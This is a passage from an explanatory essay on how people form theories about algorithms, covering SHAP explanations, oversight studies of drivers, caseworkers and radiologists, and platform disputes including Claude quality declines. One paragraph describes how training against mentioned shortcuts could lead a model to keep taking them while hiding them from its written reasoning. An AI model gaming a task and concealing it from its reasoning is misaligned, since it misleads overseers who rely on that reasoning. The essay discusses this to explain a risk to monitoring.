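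The shading came from a widely used method called SHAP, which takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the facts the model used. Its explanation of a single case can be exact and still mislead people about the model as a whole. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk for applicants who have missed payments and have no steady income, and 20% for everyone else. If half of all applicants have missed payments, half have no steady income, and the two problems are unrelated, the average prediction is 30%.

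| Applicant | Predicted risk | Contribution of payment record | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and no steady income | 60% | +15 points | +15 points |
| Missed payments but a steady income | 20% | +5 points | −15 points |

To calculate the contribution of the payment record in the second row, the method adds the two facts in both possible orders and averages the changes in expected risk. Adding the missed payments first raises the risk from 30% to 40%. Adding them after the steady income leaves it at 20%, so the average contribution is five percentage points. Someone who reads both rows will probably conclude that missed payments always raise an applicant's predicted risk. But they make no difference for people with a steady income, because the model predicts 20% either way.

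Chromik and colleagues point out that people who can name a system's parts tend to think they know how the parts work together. Lists of factors encourage this belief. A lender who has seen the facts and their effects in 16 cases may feel able to predict the seventeenth, and will discover any mistake only by trying. Having to stop and check improves people's judgement, or at least makes them less confident, as it does with beliefs about prompting habits and useless drugs.

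### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People who can predict what a system will do may still fail to notice its mistakes. The best evidence comes from four experiments with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In the first, 1,250 Americans estimated the prices of New York apartments with or without the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see how much each fact added to the price, while others saw only the result.

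The researchers chose the formulas and apartments so that everyone with a formula saw the same predicted prices for all but one apartment. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the formula would predict for each of 12 new ones. Then they saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The experiment separately measured how well people could predict the formula, how closely they followed it, and whether they corrected it when it was wrong.

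People who could see inside the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its results, which agrees with Popowski and colleagues' finding that people can learn a ranking rule if it forms a single familiar idea. But they did not follow the formula more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-fact version, although following it would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments.

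The formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The last apartment in the test was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both formulas priced it far too high. People who could see the formula could have spotted the problem, because the screen showed that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000. Yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

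Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before hearing about the formula and revised their estimates afterward. People who could see the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between people who could and couldn't see the formula almost disappeared. Seeing the formula therefore did little harm when people had a reason to look at the apartment as well.

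These results come from large samples, but the evidence on serious errors rests on very few apartments. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from its prediction. Having a formula improved estimates for ordinary apartments, but for this one, people who had no formula at all gave better estimates than people who had one. An aid that usually improves decisions can therefore worsen them in unusual cases, where a human check is most valuable.

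A more recent experiment found a similar problem with explanations of single decisions. For *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's rating of the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Ratings by six graduate students in psychology served as the correct answers. Three of the algorithm's ratings agreed with these, and the other three were 40 points too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade, had affected the algorithm's rating.

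The researchers had designed the charts to reveal the errors. When a rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a serious weakness, though the CV listed an above-average grade. Participants who compared the two should have seen that something was wrong.

People who saw charts felt they understood the algorithm better than people who did not (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they also followed its wrong ratings more closely. The charts had no clear effect when the ratings were right. They did not raise people's stated trust in the algorithm, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

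Participants caught a good part of the errors. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of 27 points when it was wrong and 15 when it was right. The charts weakened this correction only a little, accounting for about 3% of the variation between people. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect and found the weakening in an additional analysis, so it needs another test.

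They suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may be convincing, whatever it contains, which would make the charts partly placebic. But the charts also contained several low scores that agreed with the low rating, and participants may have taken these as further evidence against the applicant. A third group given empty explanations would help separate the two possibilities. The paper, published in 2026, supports the older findings. But its participants took part in August and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show how people now respond to explanations written by chatbots.

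### Chatbots that explain themselves

A SHAP chart comes from a calculation on the model. When someone asks a chatbot why it recommended a hotel, the model generates the explanation token by token, just as it generated the recommendation. The explanation may be correct, but this process doesn't guarantee that it describes what produced the recommendation.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more closely connected to the answer, because the model generates the answer with it in context. But something in the request can still influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

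Researchers can test whether explanations leave out something that affected a decision by changing one detail of a request. Suppose a chatbot advises against hiring someone and cites a lack of experience. A researcher could send the same application 100 times under one name and 100 times under another. If the chatbot rejects the application 70 times under the first name and 40 times under the second, the name changed about 30 decisions in every 100. If none of the explanations mentions the name, they all leave out a factor that affected the results.

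Training could also make a model's written reasoning less complete. Suppose a company wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts, or scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, and penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. In the second case, anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would wrongly think that the model's behaviour had improved, just as a moderation filter seems to improve when users stop writing the posts that it wrongly removes.

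Companies might create a similar problem by training chatbots on users' ratings of their explanations. People who feel they understand will probably give high ratings, and both the loan study and the hiring study found that this feeling is unreliable. Hunsicker and colleagues warn that language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, which could lead people to trust wrong answers.

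A chatbot's explanation can help a user catch errors even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. If the chatbot puts the cost of a loan at $12,000 and shows the sums, the user can check them. If it cites a law, the user can look it up. But the same explanation may not help someone who wants to know whether the model is biased, because that person needs to know what actually influenced the answer.

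### What platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, requires two kinds of explanation. Article 17 covers individual decisions. When a platform removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to describe the restriction and the facts behind it, name the law or rule, disclose any use of automation and explain how to appeal. The Act's preamble lists shadow bans among the restrictions on visibility.

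A good statement of reasons should help people catch errors, because it makes a specific claim about something they know well. If a platform says it hid a photograph for nudity, the person who took it can tell whether it shows any. A statement that cites only the "community guidelines" would be close to a placebic explanation. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring statements to be as precise as reasonably possible and to give users enough information to appeal.

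The Act also changes what users can infer from not receiving a statement. If the platform obeys the law, they can conclude that a drop in views did not come from a penalty under its rules. The platform may still have ranked the post low because its model predicted that few people would like it, and Article 17 doesn't require a statement for that. But users can't tell from the lack of a statement whether the platform is obeying the law, so those who already suspect a secret penalty won't find it very reassuring.

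Article 27, which covers recommender systems in general, requires platforms to set out the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some matter more than others. These disclosures resemble the explanations that Rader and colleagues tested, so they may make people more aware of the ranking without helping them judge whether a particular choice was correct. They may also lead people to think they understand the system because they can name the factors.

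Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not profile the user. Switching between the two versions could teach people more than a list of factors does, because they can find posts that the personalised feed left out, much as participants did with FeedVis. The user won't learn why those posts were missing, but will at least have specific omissions to try to explain.

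*Behind the Feed* (2026) proposes a classification of the labels, buttons and notices that social media companies use to explain their algorithms, and observes that users have little or no way to verify these explanations. Outsiders have occasionally managed to check them. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes a study of the "why am I seeing this?" button that Facebook added to advertisements in 2017. Researchers bought their own advertisements, compared Facebook's explanations with the campaigns they controlled, and found that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Ordinary users could not have discovered this by pressing the button, and may have become more confident in a less accurate theory of how advertisements are targeted.

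X has gone further than listing the main factors by publishing its ranking code and weights. This made some theories more accurate, since anyone can now see that a predicted reply counts for more than a predicted like. It also made some false ones seem more authoritative, such as the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Even people who post and read the formula correctly can't use it to predict how a post will do, because they can't see the probabilities that go into it.

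The file of labels that X offers its more active users is a less impressive disclosure, but it may be more useful for catching errors. Like a statement of reasons, it concerns the user's own posts. Users have to trust that the file is complete, and a label doesn't show how the system arrived at it. But someone who finds their recipe labelled as spam can recognise the mistake without understanding the formula.

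## Field studies of people who supervise automated systems

People who supervise automated systems can err by relying on them too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms of it: a person may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or act on a wrong recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. The opposite error is rejecting good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when people ignore a tool because they have seen it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

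Counting overrides doesn't reveal either error. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and its supervisor overrides it 10 times. She corrects every mistake if she picks the right cases, but if she picks at random, she will on average correct one mistake and reverse nine correct decisions. A researcher can't tell which happened without knowing the right decision in each case, and most workplaces have no record of it.

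### Drivers and what the car can see

*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* draws on interviews with 16 Americans who regularly drove a partly self-driving car and had owned it for at least six months. Thirteen were men, and 12 drove Teslas. The cars could steer and control their speed, but the drivers had to be ready to take over. Many of their theories concerned what the car could see or how it would react:

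| What a driver believed | What the driver did |
|---|---|
| The car can't cope with crowds of pedestrians | Kept the automation off near a busy boardwalk |
| It follows painted lines even where they lead into an obstacle | Took the wheel at roadworks where the line ran under a concrete barrier |
| It slows down too late after leaving a highway | Stepped in on reaching rural roads |
| It sometimes brakes for no reason, and harder than a person would | Did not trust it on snow |

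The driver at the roadworks was right to take the wheel, but he could see the barrier and didn't need a theory to know he was in danger. A theory is more useful beforehand, because a driver who expects trouble at roadworks will already be paying attention.

Other theories could make a driver too confident. One man's car had swerved around a deer but driven through boxes and potholes. The researchers call his explanation a theory about size, though the boxes and potholes he described were large too. Perhaps the car detected the deer because it was moving, or perhaps he was lucky. A driver who concluded from this one incident that the car avoids deer might react too late to the next deer. Another driver said that on familiar highways "you can sing and dance and eat dinner", as long as you hold the wheel and watch the road. A third described her car suddenly braking at 75 miles per hour with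 traffic behind her. She suspected that overpass shadows caused the braking but had no way to check.

The study can't show which takeovers were necessary. Only one driver supplied her car's data logs, which she could request because she lived in California. Even a complete log would not record what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone. A driver who always takes over at roundabouts will never find out whether the car has learned to handle them, just as people who disguise a word online never find out whether the plain word would have been safe. Some takeovers were not decisions at all, because some drivers switched the automation off by touching the brake out of habit, and sometimes the car handed back control by itself, once in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway.

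The researchers recruited regular users, so they probably missed anyone who gave up on the automation after a fright. None of the 16 drivers knew whether others had the same problems. Whenever his car jerked at the gravel road to his home, one driver pressed a button that sent a recording to the manufacturer's engineers. An update eventually helped, and he gave his reports some of the credit, but he couldn't tell whether anyone had used them.

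### Guessing what moves a risk score

Drivers usually see at once what the car has done, but caseworkers who decide whether to investigate a family may wait months to learn whether they were right, if they ever do. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) studied nine call screeners and four supervisors at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016 the county has used a tool that searches public records about everyone named in a report and scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and the supervisor decides.

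The county publishes documents about the model, but it deliberately tells its workers little, in case they manipulate what they enter. So the workers developed their own theories. They placed informal bets on a score before running the tool, and discussed results that surprised them. Some ran it with and without a particular relative and compared the scores. This is a better test than most social media users can manage, because it changes one thing at a time. Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' beliefs with the model's documentation:

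| What workers believed | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a report raise the score | Partly correct: more parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raise it, but more children lower it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: records of drug abuse raise it slightly, but some mental health diagnoses lower it, and the model stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
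| The current allegations have little or no effect (a belief of some workers) | Wrong: since 2018 the model has used the broad type of allegation |

These beliefs affected decisions. A worker who saw a high score would look for its cause and ask whether that cause mattered in this case. If a family had many earlier reports because two parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, the worker might discount the score. Such a judgment requires a roughly correct theory of the tool and a fact about the family that the tool lacks. In one case, workers overrode a high score that seemed to come from a father's record, because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they ordered an investigation despite a low score, because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who wasn't in the tool's data.

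The same reasoning can go wrong if the worker misjudges the cause of the score. The model uses hundreds of pieces of information, but one screener admitted that colleagues constantly assumed a single factor was driving the score. If they attribute a high score to old custody disputes when it comes from something more serious, they may dismiss a warning they should have heeded. A worker who wrongly thinks the score ignores the allegations may also count them twice, once in the score and once in their own judgement. Another worker knew that the allegations affected the score and was reluctant to enter too many in case they raised it unfairly, so a correct theory also affected the data that the tool and the supervisor received.

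Workers sometimes followed the tool without believing it. A supervisor who wanted to close a case with a score of 18 or more had to explain why in writing, and staff knew that an analytics team monitored how often supervisors did this. Some said they had agreed with high scores against their own judgement. These decisions would look like automation bias in the county's records.

It is also unclear what a correct decision would be. The tool predicts events over two years, while the workers mainly asked whether a child was safe now. A teenager who skips school may have a high long-term risk but be in no immediate danger, so a high score and a worker's decision to close the case could both be correct.

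### Checking the caseworkers' decisions

A fault in the Allegheny tool allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to test whether workers noticed wrong scores. For some time after the tool's launch, database searches wrongly returned zeros for some records, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. The researchers calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Workers could read many of the same records, so a low score for a family with a long history may have made them suspicious.

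This is good evidence that the workers were not following the tool blindly. But the study judged correctness by the model's recalculated score rather than by what happened to the child. It therefore shows that the workers could tell when the tool wasn't working as designed, but doesn't prove that they would notice a mistake in the design.

Other researchers compared the workers' decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. Their summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), reports that workers reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. One worker, for example, thought it irrelevant that somebody had been in prison ten years earlier. A smaller disparity is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the workers chose the right families to investigate.

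In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a later trial of a similar tool in another US county, where teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. The researchers randomly chose the families for which a team could consult the tool, in a total sample of 4,681. Teams used it in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for child injuries, an independent record of harm, were 21% lower in the group with access to the tool than in the comparison group, although the teams did not order more investigations overall.

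Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm, but no more of those with high scores, so they were not simply following the scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through old records and let them focus more on recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the workers and the tool together did better than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting an algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the tool helped the workers than that they corrected its mistakes.

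These workers also had a clear idea of what information the tool used, unlike their colleagues in Allegheny County. That may have helped them, but the trial did not compare informed workers with uninformed ones.

### Radiologists and unexplained results

Doctors can also examine the evidence behind a machine's result if they have the time and suitable images. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months from early 2019 observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital, and watched more than 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists made their own judgement first and then looked at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In every department, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's judgement more often than not.

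Only the lung specialists regularly changed their minds. When the AI marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast, scrolled through the surrounding tissue and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist who found three unexpected marks accepted two and rejected the third. They often didn't know why the AI had marked a spot, but they could check for themselves whether it looked like a nodule, a small growth that might be cancer.

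The breast specialists mostly dismissed the AI's marks after a quick look. Each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a typical case. They had come to believe that the AI marked almost anything, including harmless scars, so they saw little reason to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely too much on automation. Here, time pressure seems to have encouraged the specialists to ignore the AI, perhaps because they already had an opinion when they saw its result, so ignoring it was the quickest option.

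In the third department, radiologists estimated the age of children's bones by comparing a hand X-ray with pictures in a textbook. The AI gave ages in years and months, while the textbook had one picture per year. The radiologists guessed at the AI's reasoning, and two wondered whether it was using the wrist bones, which they considered less reliable. They could do little with this theory because they had only the one X-ray to look at again, so they usually kept their original answer. Software existed that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind each estimate, but the hospital had not installed it.

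Nobody knows which department handled the AI best, because Lebovitz and colleagues had no full record of what later happened to the patients. In one case, a breast specialist recalled a patient because of an area that the AI had not marked, and after further images a colleague judged it harmless. The AI may have been right, but the evidence for that is another radiologist's judgement. The bone-age tool's accuracy figure has a similar weakness. Published tests found that the tool agreed with radiologists in more than 95% of cases, but this is little help in determining who is right when they disagree.

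Agreement can be misleading too. One lung specialist felt "very comfortable" reporting no nodules when neither she nor the AI had found any. Suppose each misses one nodule in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. But if they miss the same ones, perhaps because a rib hides them on the scan, both will miss one in ten, and the AI's agreement adds no safety. Someone who thinks of the AI as an independent second opinion could easily overlook this.

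Time was also short in the workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held with psychologists and computer scientists for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, but found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out which answers the AI was likely to mark badly and concentrate on those, or on borderline marks. This is a sensible use of a folk theory, but it leaves unexpected kinds of error unchecked. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better software, so they are not evidence of how many errors each approach would catch at work.

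### Whether people and AI do better together

Laboratory experiments usually have known correct answers, which field studies lack. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary).

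People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). It mattered a great deal which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study illustrate the pattern:

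| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Suppose that people choose at random when to follow the AI, and do so in a share q of cases. On the hotel reviews, their accuracy would be:

accuracy = 55% + q × (73% − 55%)

If q is 0.78, this gives 69%, so people who followed the AI about four times in five, with no idea when it was wrong, would have done just as well as the real participants. On the birds, random choice could give at most 81%. The participants scored 90%, so they must often have known when to trust the AI, or have looked again when it disagreed with them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

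If this pattern still holds, human correction will reduce accuracy in more and more tasks as AI improves. According to Knowable Magazine, AI already matches or exceeds doctors' performance in radiology. But the average from these experiments is an imperfect guide to oversight. Accuracy counts all errors equally, while a supervisor who spoils a few easy decisions may be worth having if she prevents one disaster. Also, in many laboratory tasks, such as judging hotel reviews, the person has no information that the AI lacks. The Allegheny workers who knew that a father was in jail did have such information.

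Another possibility is to divide the work between people and AI in advance. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar recommend this for radiology, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested this. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they do not show whether it helps.

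Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. A typical study had 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers, and only ten papers included any conditions with feedback. The table gives the average g against the better of the two alone, with 95% credible intervals (the ranges that probably contain the true values):

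| Results included | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those where the AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results, which fits the laboratory finding that an explanation can make people slower to correct a mistake. With feedback, people might learn which explanations to distrust. But no study compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The most encouraging figure in the table comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues rightly call for experiments that vary the feedback.

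How much feedback supervisors get depends on the job and often on the decision. Drivers see at once when their car brakes for no reason, but they don't see what it would have done if they hadn't taken over. A radiologist who sends a patient for more tests may hear the result, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, about 70% of reports did not lead to an investigation, and many of those families never heard from the agency. Unless someone reported the child again, the workers had little chance of learning that they had been wrong to close the case.

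## Cases in which users' suspicions were put to a company, court or regulator

Ordinary users get even less feedback than professional supervisors. Someone who suspects that a feed is burying her posts will normally never find out whether she was right. In a few cases, though, so many people complained, or one person complained so persistently, that somebody with access to the system had to answer. Many of these disputes involved a user-led audit, a test that users design and run, often together.

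### TikTok after the sale

In January 2026 TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, handed the app's US business to a joint venture in which new investors hold about 80%. One of the largest is the software company Oracle, whose head, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Donald Trump. Within days, some users' videos would not load or showed zero views. According to NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), users' complaints covered videos about immigration raids and fatal shootings in Minneapolis. Many people concluded that the new owners were censoring the app and protested on X under the hashtag #TikTokCensorship.

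TikTok blamed a power outage at a data centre, and Oracle attributed the outage to a winter storm. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) reports TikTok's explanation that a bug temporarily showed creators zero views even if people had watched their videos. To test the censorship theory against the outage explanation, users needed to know whether cooking videos were failing as often as videos about immigration raids, but most knew only what had happened to their own videos. An outage that affected every subject equally would still have produced many failed political videos in a week when many people were posting about Minneapolis.

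The outage less convincingly explains why some people who tried to send the name "Epstein" in a direct message got a notice that the message might break TikTok's rules. That looks more like the result of a moderation filter than of a server losing power. When NPR tested this, some accounts could send the name and others could not. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was still looking for the cause. Sending a different name from a blocked account, and then "Epstein" again, would have helped to show whether the name itself caused the block.

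California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opened a review on 26 January to determine whether TikTok had broken state law. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed criticism of Trump but did not elaborate, according to The Standard's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing content critical of Trump*. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reports that the office had tried to send a message containing "Epstein" and received a warning. If that was the only test, it confirmed that TikTok had blocked a word in a private message, but not that it was suppressing criticism of Trump.

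Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) lists the review as under deliberation on 27 January, and the state does not appear to have published a finding since. Ibrahim and Girmay's audit of TikTok can't resolve the allegation because it covers April. Meanwhile, the research firm Sensor Tower told the Associated Press that daily removals of the app rose 130% above their recent average, although the number of daily users still grew by 2%.

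### Women who became men on LinkedIn

LinkedIn users ran more elaborate tests. In 2025 many women on the site noticed that fewer people were seeing their posts, and some suspected that its algorithm favoured men. Rosseinsky, in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, traces these tests to two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to publish the same post as they did at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts reached more people. Other women then changed the gender on their profiles. Telford, in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, describes several of these attempts, including one by Cass Cooper, a Black writer whose posts then reached fewer people.

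| Who ran the test | What happened | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, with two men | The men's posts reached more people | The authors, their followers and their history on the site |
| Megan Cornish, for a week | Her impressions roughly quadrupled | ChatGPT had reworded her profile and some old posts in a more "male" style |
| Nicole Ratcliffe, for 48 hours | Her reach rose | She also changed her name to Nick and added a male photograph |
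| Felice Ayling, for about three months | Her impressions more than doubled | The period, and whatever changed on LinkedIn during it |
| Cass Cooper, for as little as a day | Her reach fell when she posed as a white man, and further as a Black man | The posts and the days |

Ayling's test is the most informative of these because she says she changed only the setting, then forgot about it and went on writing as before. But she had no comparison for the same months with the setting unchanged. Cornish's results are harder to interpret because the old posts she reworked had done badly, so they were likely to do better the second time anyway. The same goes for Rachel Maron, whose reposted material got 30,717 impressions after earlier receiving fewer than 150. The increase is huge, but a post's reach can vary enormously.

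Which results people publish also matters. Suppose 1,000 women change the setting, it has no effect, and one in 20 would have seen her reach quadruple that week anyway. Fifty women will see their reach quadruple after the change, and the other 950 will have less reason to write about what happened. However, Telford found people of both sexes who reported no meaningful change.

Even identical posts published at the same time don't make a fair comparison between two people. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) covers nearly 65,000 sets of posts with the same text in the same feed on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. It reports that copies by authors who were new to the feed ranked lower. LinkedIn may work differently, but an author's history is an obvious input for a ranking algorithm. Gallop had also built her following over 20 years, and many of those followers may rarely open the site.

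LinkedIn replied that its systems do not use gender to decide who sees a post. According to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, the company examined some of the users' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced the results. This answers the accusation that changing the gender setting changes the ranking. Like YouTube's reply to Black creators, it is a weaker answer to complaints about outcomes, since the ranking could still favour a style of writing that men use more often. LinkedIn had recently added large language models to its ranking, and Carol Kulik, a management researcher whom Telford interviewed, thought they would certainly be sensitive to gendered language.

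The difference could also come from readers. If they click more often on posts by men, an algorithm that learns from clicks will promote those posts. Social Media Today points out that this can't explain a rise for someone who changed only her private gender setting, since her readers would have seen the same name and face. LinkedIn told Rosseinsky that it regularly checks millions of posts for gender disparities, but its statement included no results that an outsider could check.

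Two later audits examined LinkedIn, but neither tested its feed for gender bias. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) tested for gender and racial bias in the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit of 70 million ranking events in the feed, which looked at industry, education and exposure to job advertisements. LinkedIn ran the auditors' queries on its own computers and protected the results so that nobody outside the company saw an individual's records. The same arrangement would presumably work for gender, and users have petitioned for an independent audit. Such an audit would now examine a different system, because LinkedIn announced in March 2026 that it had rebuilt how the feed selects posts, according to PPC Land.

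Users could easily improve their own test. A few hundred women could each toss a coin every Monday to decide which gender to list that week, change nothing else, and agree in advance to publish every result. This would test the effect of the gender setting, but not the effect of a masculine style.

### Two declines in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, complained that the model had got worse, and they were right. Chatbot users often make this complaint, and because answers vary at random, a run of bad ones can easily look like a decline. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the August complaints to three faults. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai characters might appear in an English answer. The third was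 in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one.

Some users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately serving them a worse model. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that the company directly denied ever lowering quality because of demand or the time of day. According to Anthropic, users had noticed a real decline but were wrong to think it was deliberate. Outsiders have only the company's word for that, although the dates and error rates it gave make its account more credible than a bare denial.

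Users were unlikely to find the cause by comparing their experiences. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so one person could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

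Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company therefore depended on users to notice the problem, but at first it struggled to tell their reports apart from the usual complaints.

A second episode, in the spring of 2026, turned out less favourably for the company. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes:

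| Date of the change | What Anthropic changed | Effect | Date of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | It lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Faster but somewhat less capable answers | 7 April |
| 26 March | It tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
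| 16 April | It told the model to keep its text short | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable. In the same account, the company says that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "model" means the trained network, which had not changed, but a user who pays for a programming tool and finds it less capable may not care about the distinction. Platforms rely on a similar distinction when they deny shadow banning in the narrow sense.

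Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that seven weeks without an explanation encouraged speculation, and says that Anthropic degraded the tool silently. That criticism is a little unfair about the lower default, which the company had announced in a message inside the program, but fairer about the bug, which Anthropic took more than a week to find. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic credits the solution to users who sent specific examples its engineers could reproduce, which helped the engineers more than theories about the company's motives.

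### A hidden account and a Dutch court

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a privacy activist and doctoral student in Amsterdam, used X to criticize a proposed EU law on detecting child abuse material. Other users then told him they couldn't find him (Leiden University, 2025), which was better evidence than a drop in views. X had stopped suggesting his account in searches.

Mekić asked X for an explanation. X replied a month later with a general statement that automated systems may restrict posts associated with child sexual exploitation, but neither confirmed nor denied that it had restricted him (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*). By then he had gone to court, and in January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that his posts about the law had triggered a restriction, which the company had lifted after an internal review. The system had wrongly classified his criticism of a law against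 abuse material as connected with the material itself.

Since X admitted the mistake, the judge mainly had to decide whether it should have told Mekić about the restriction. X argued that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service, and that hiding an account from suggestions did not require a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. In July 2024 the Amsterdam court rejected both arguments. It noted that his roughly 20,000 followers were a tiny fraction of X's 64 million users, so it mattered whether strangers could find him. Mekić received the $1.87 he had asked for, the part of his subscription fee for the restricted period.

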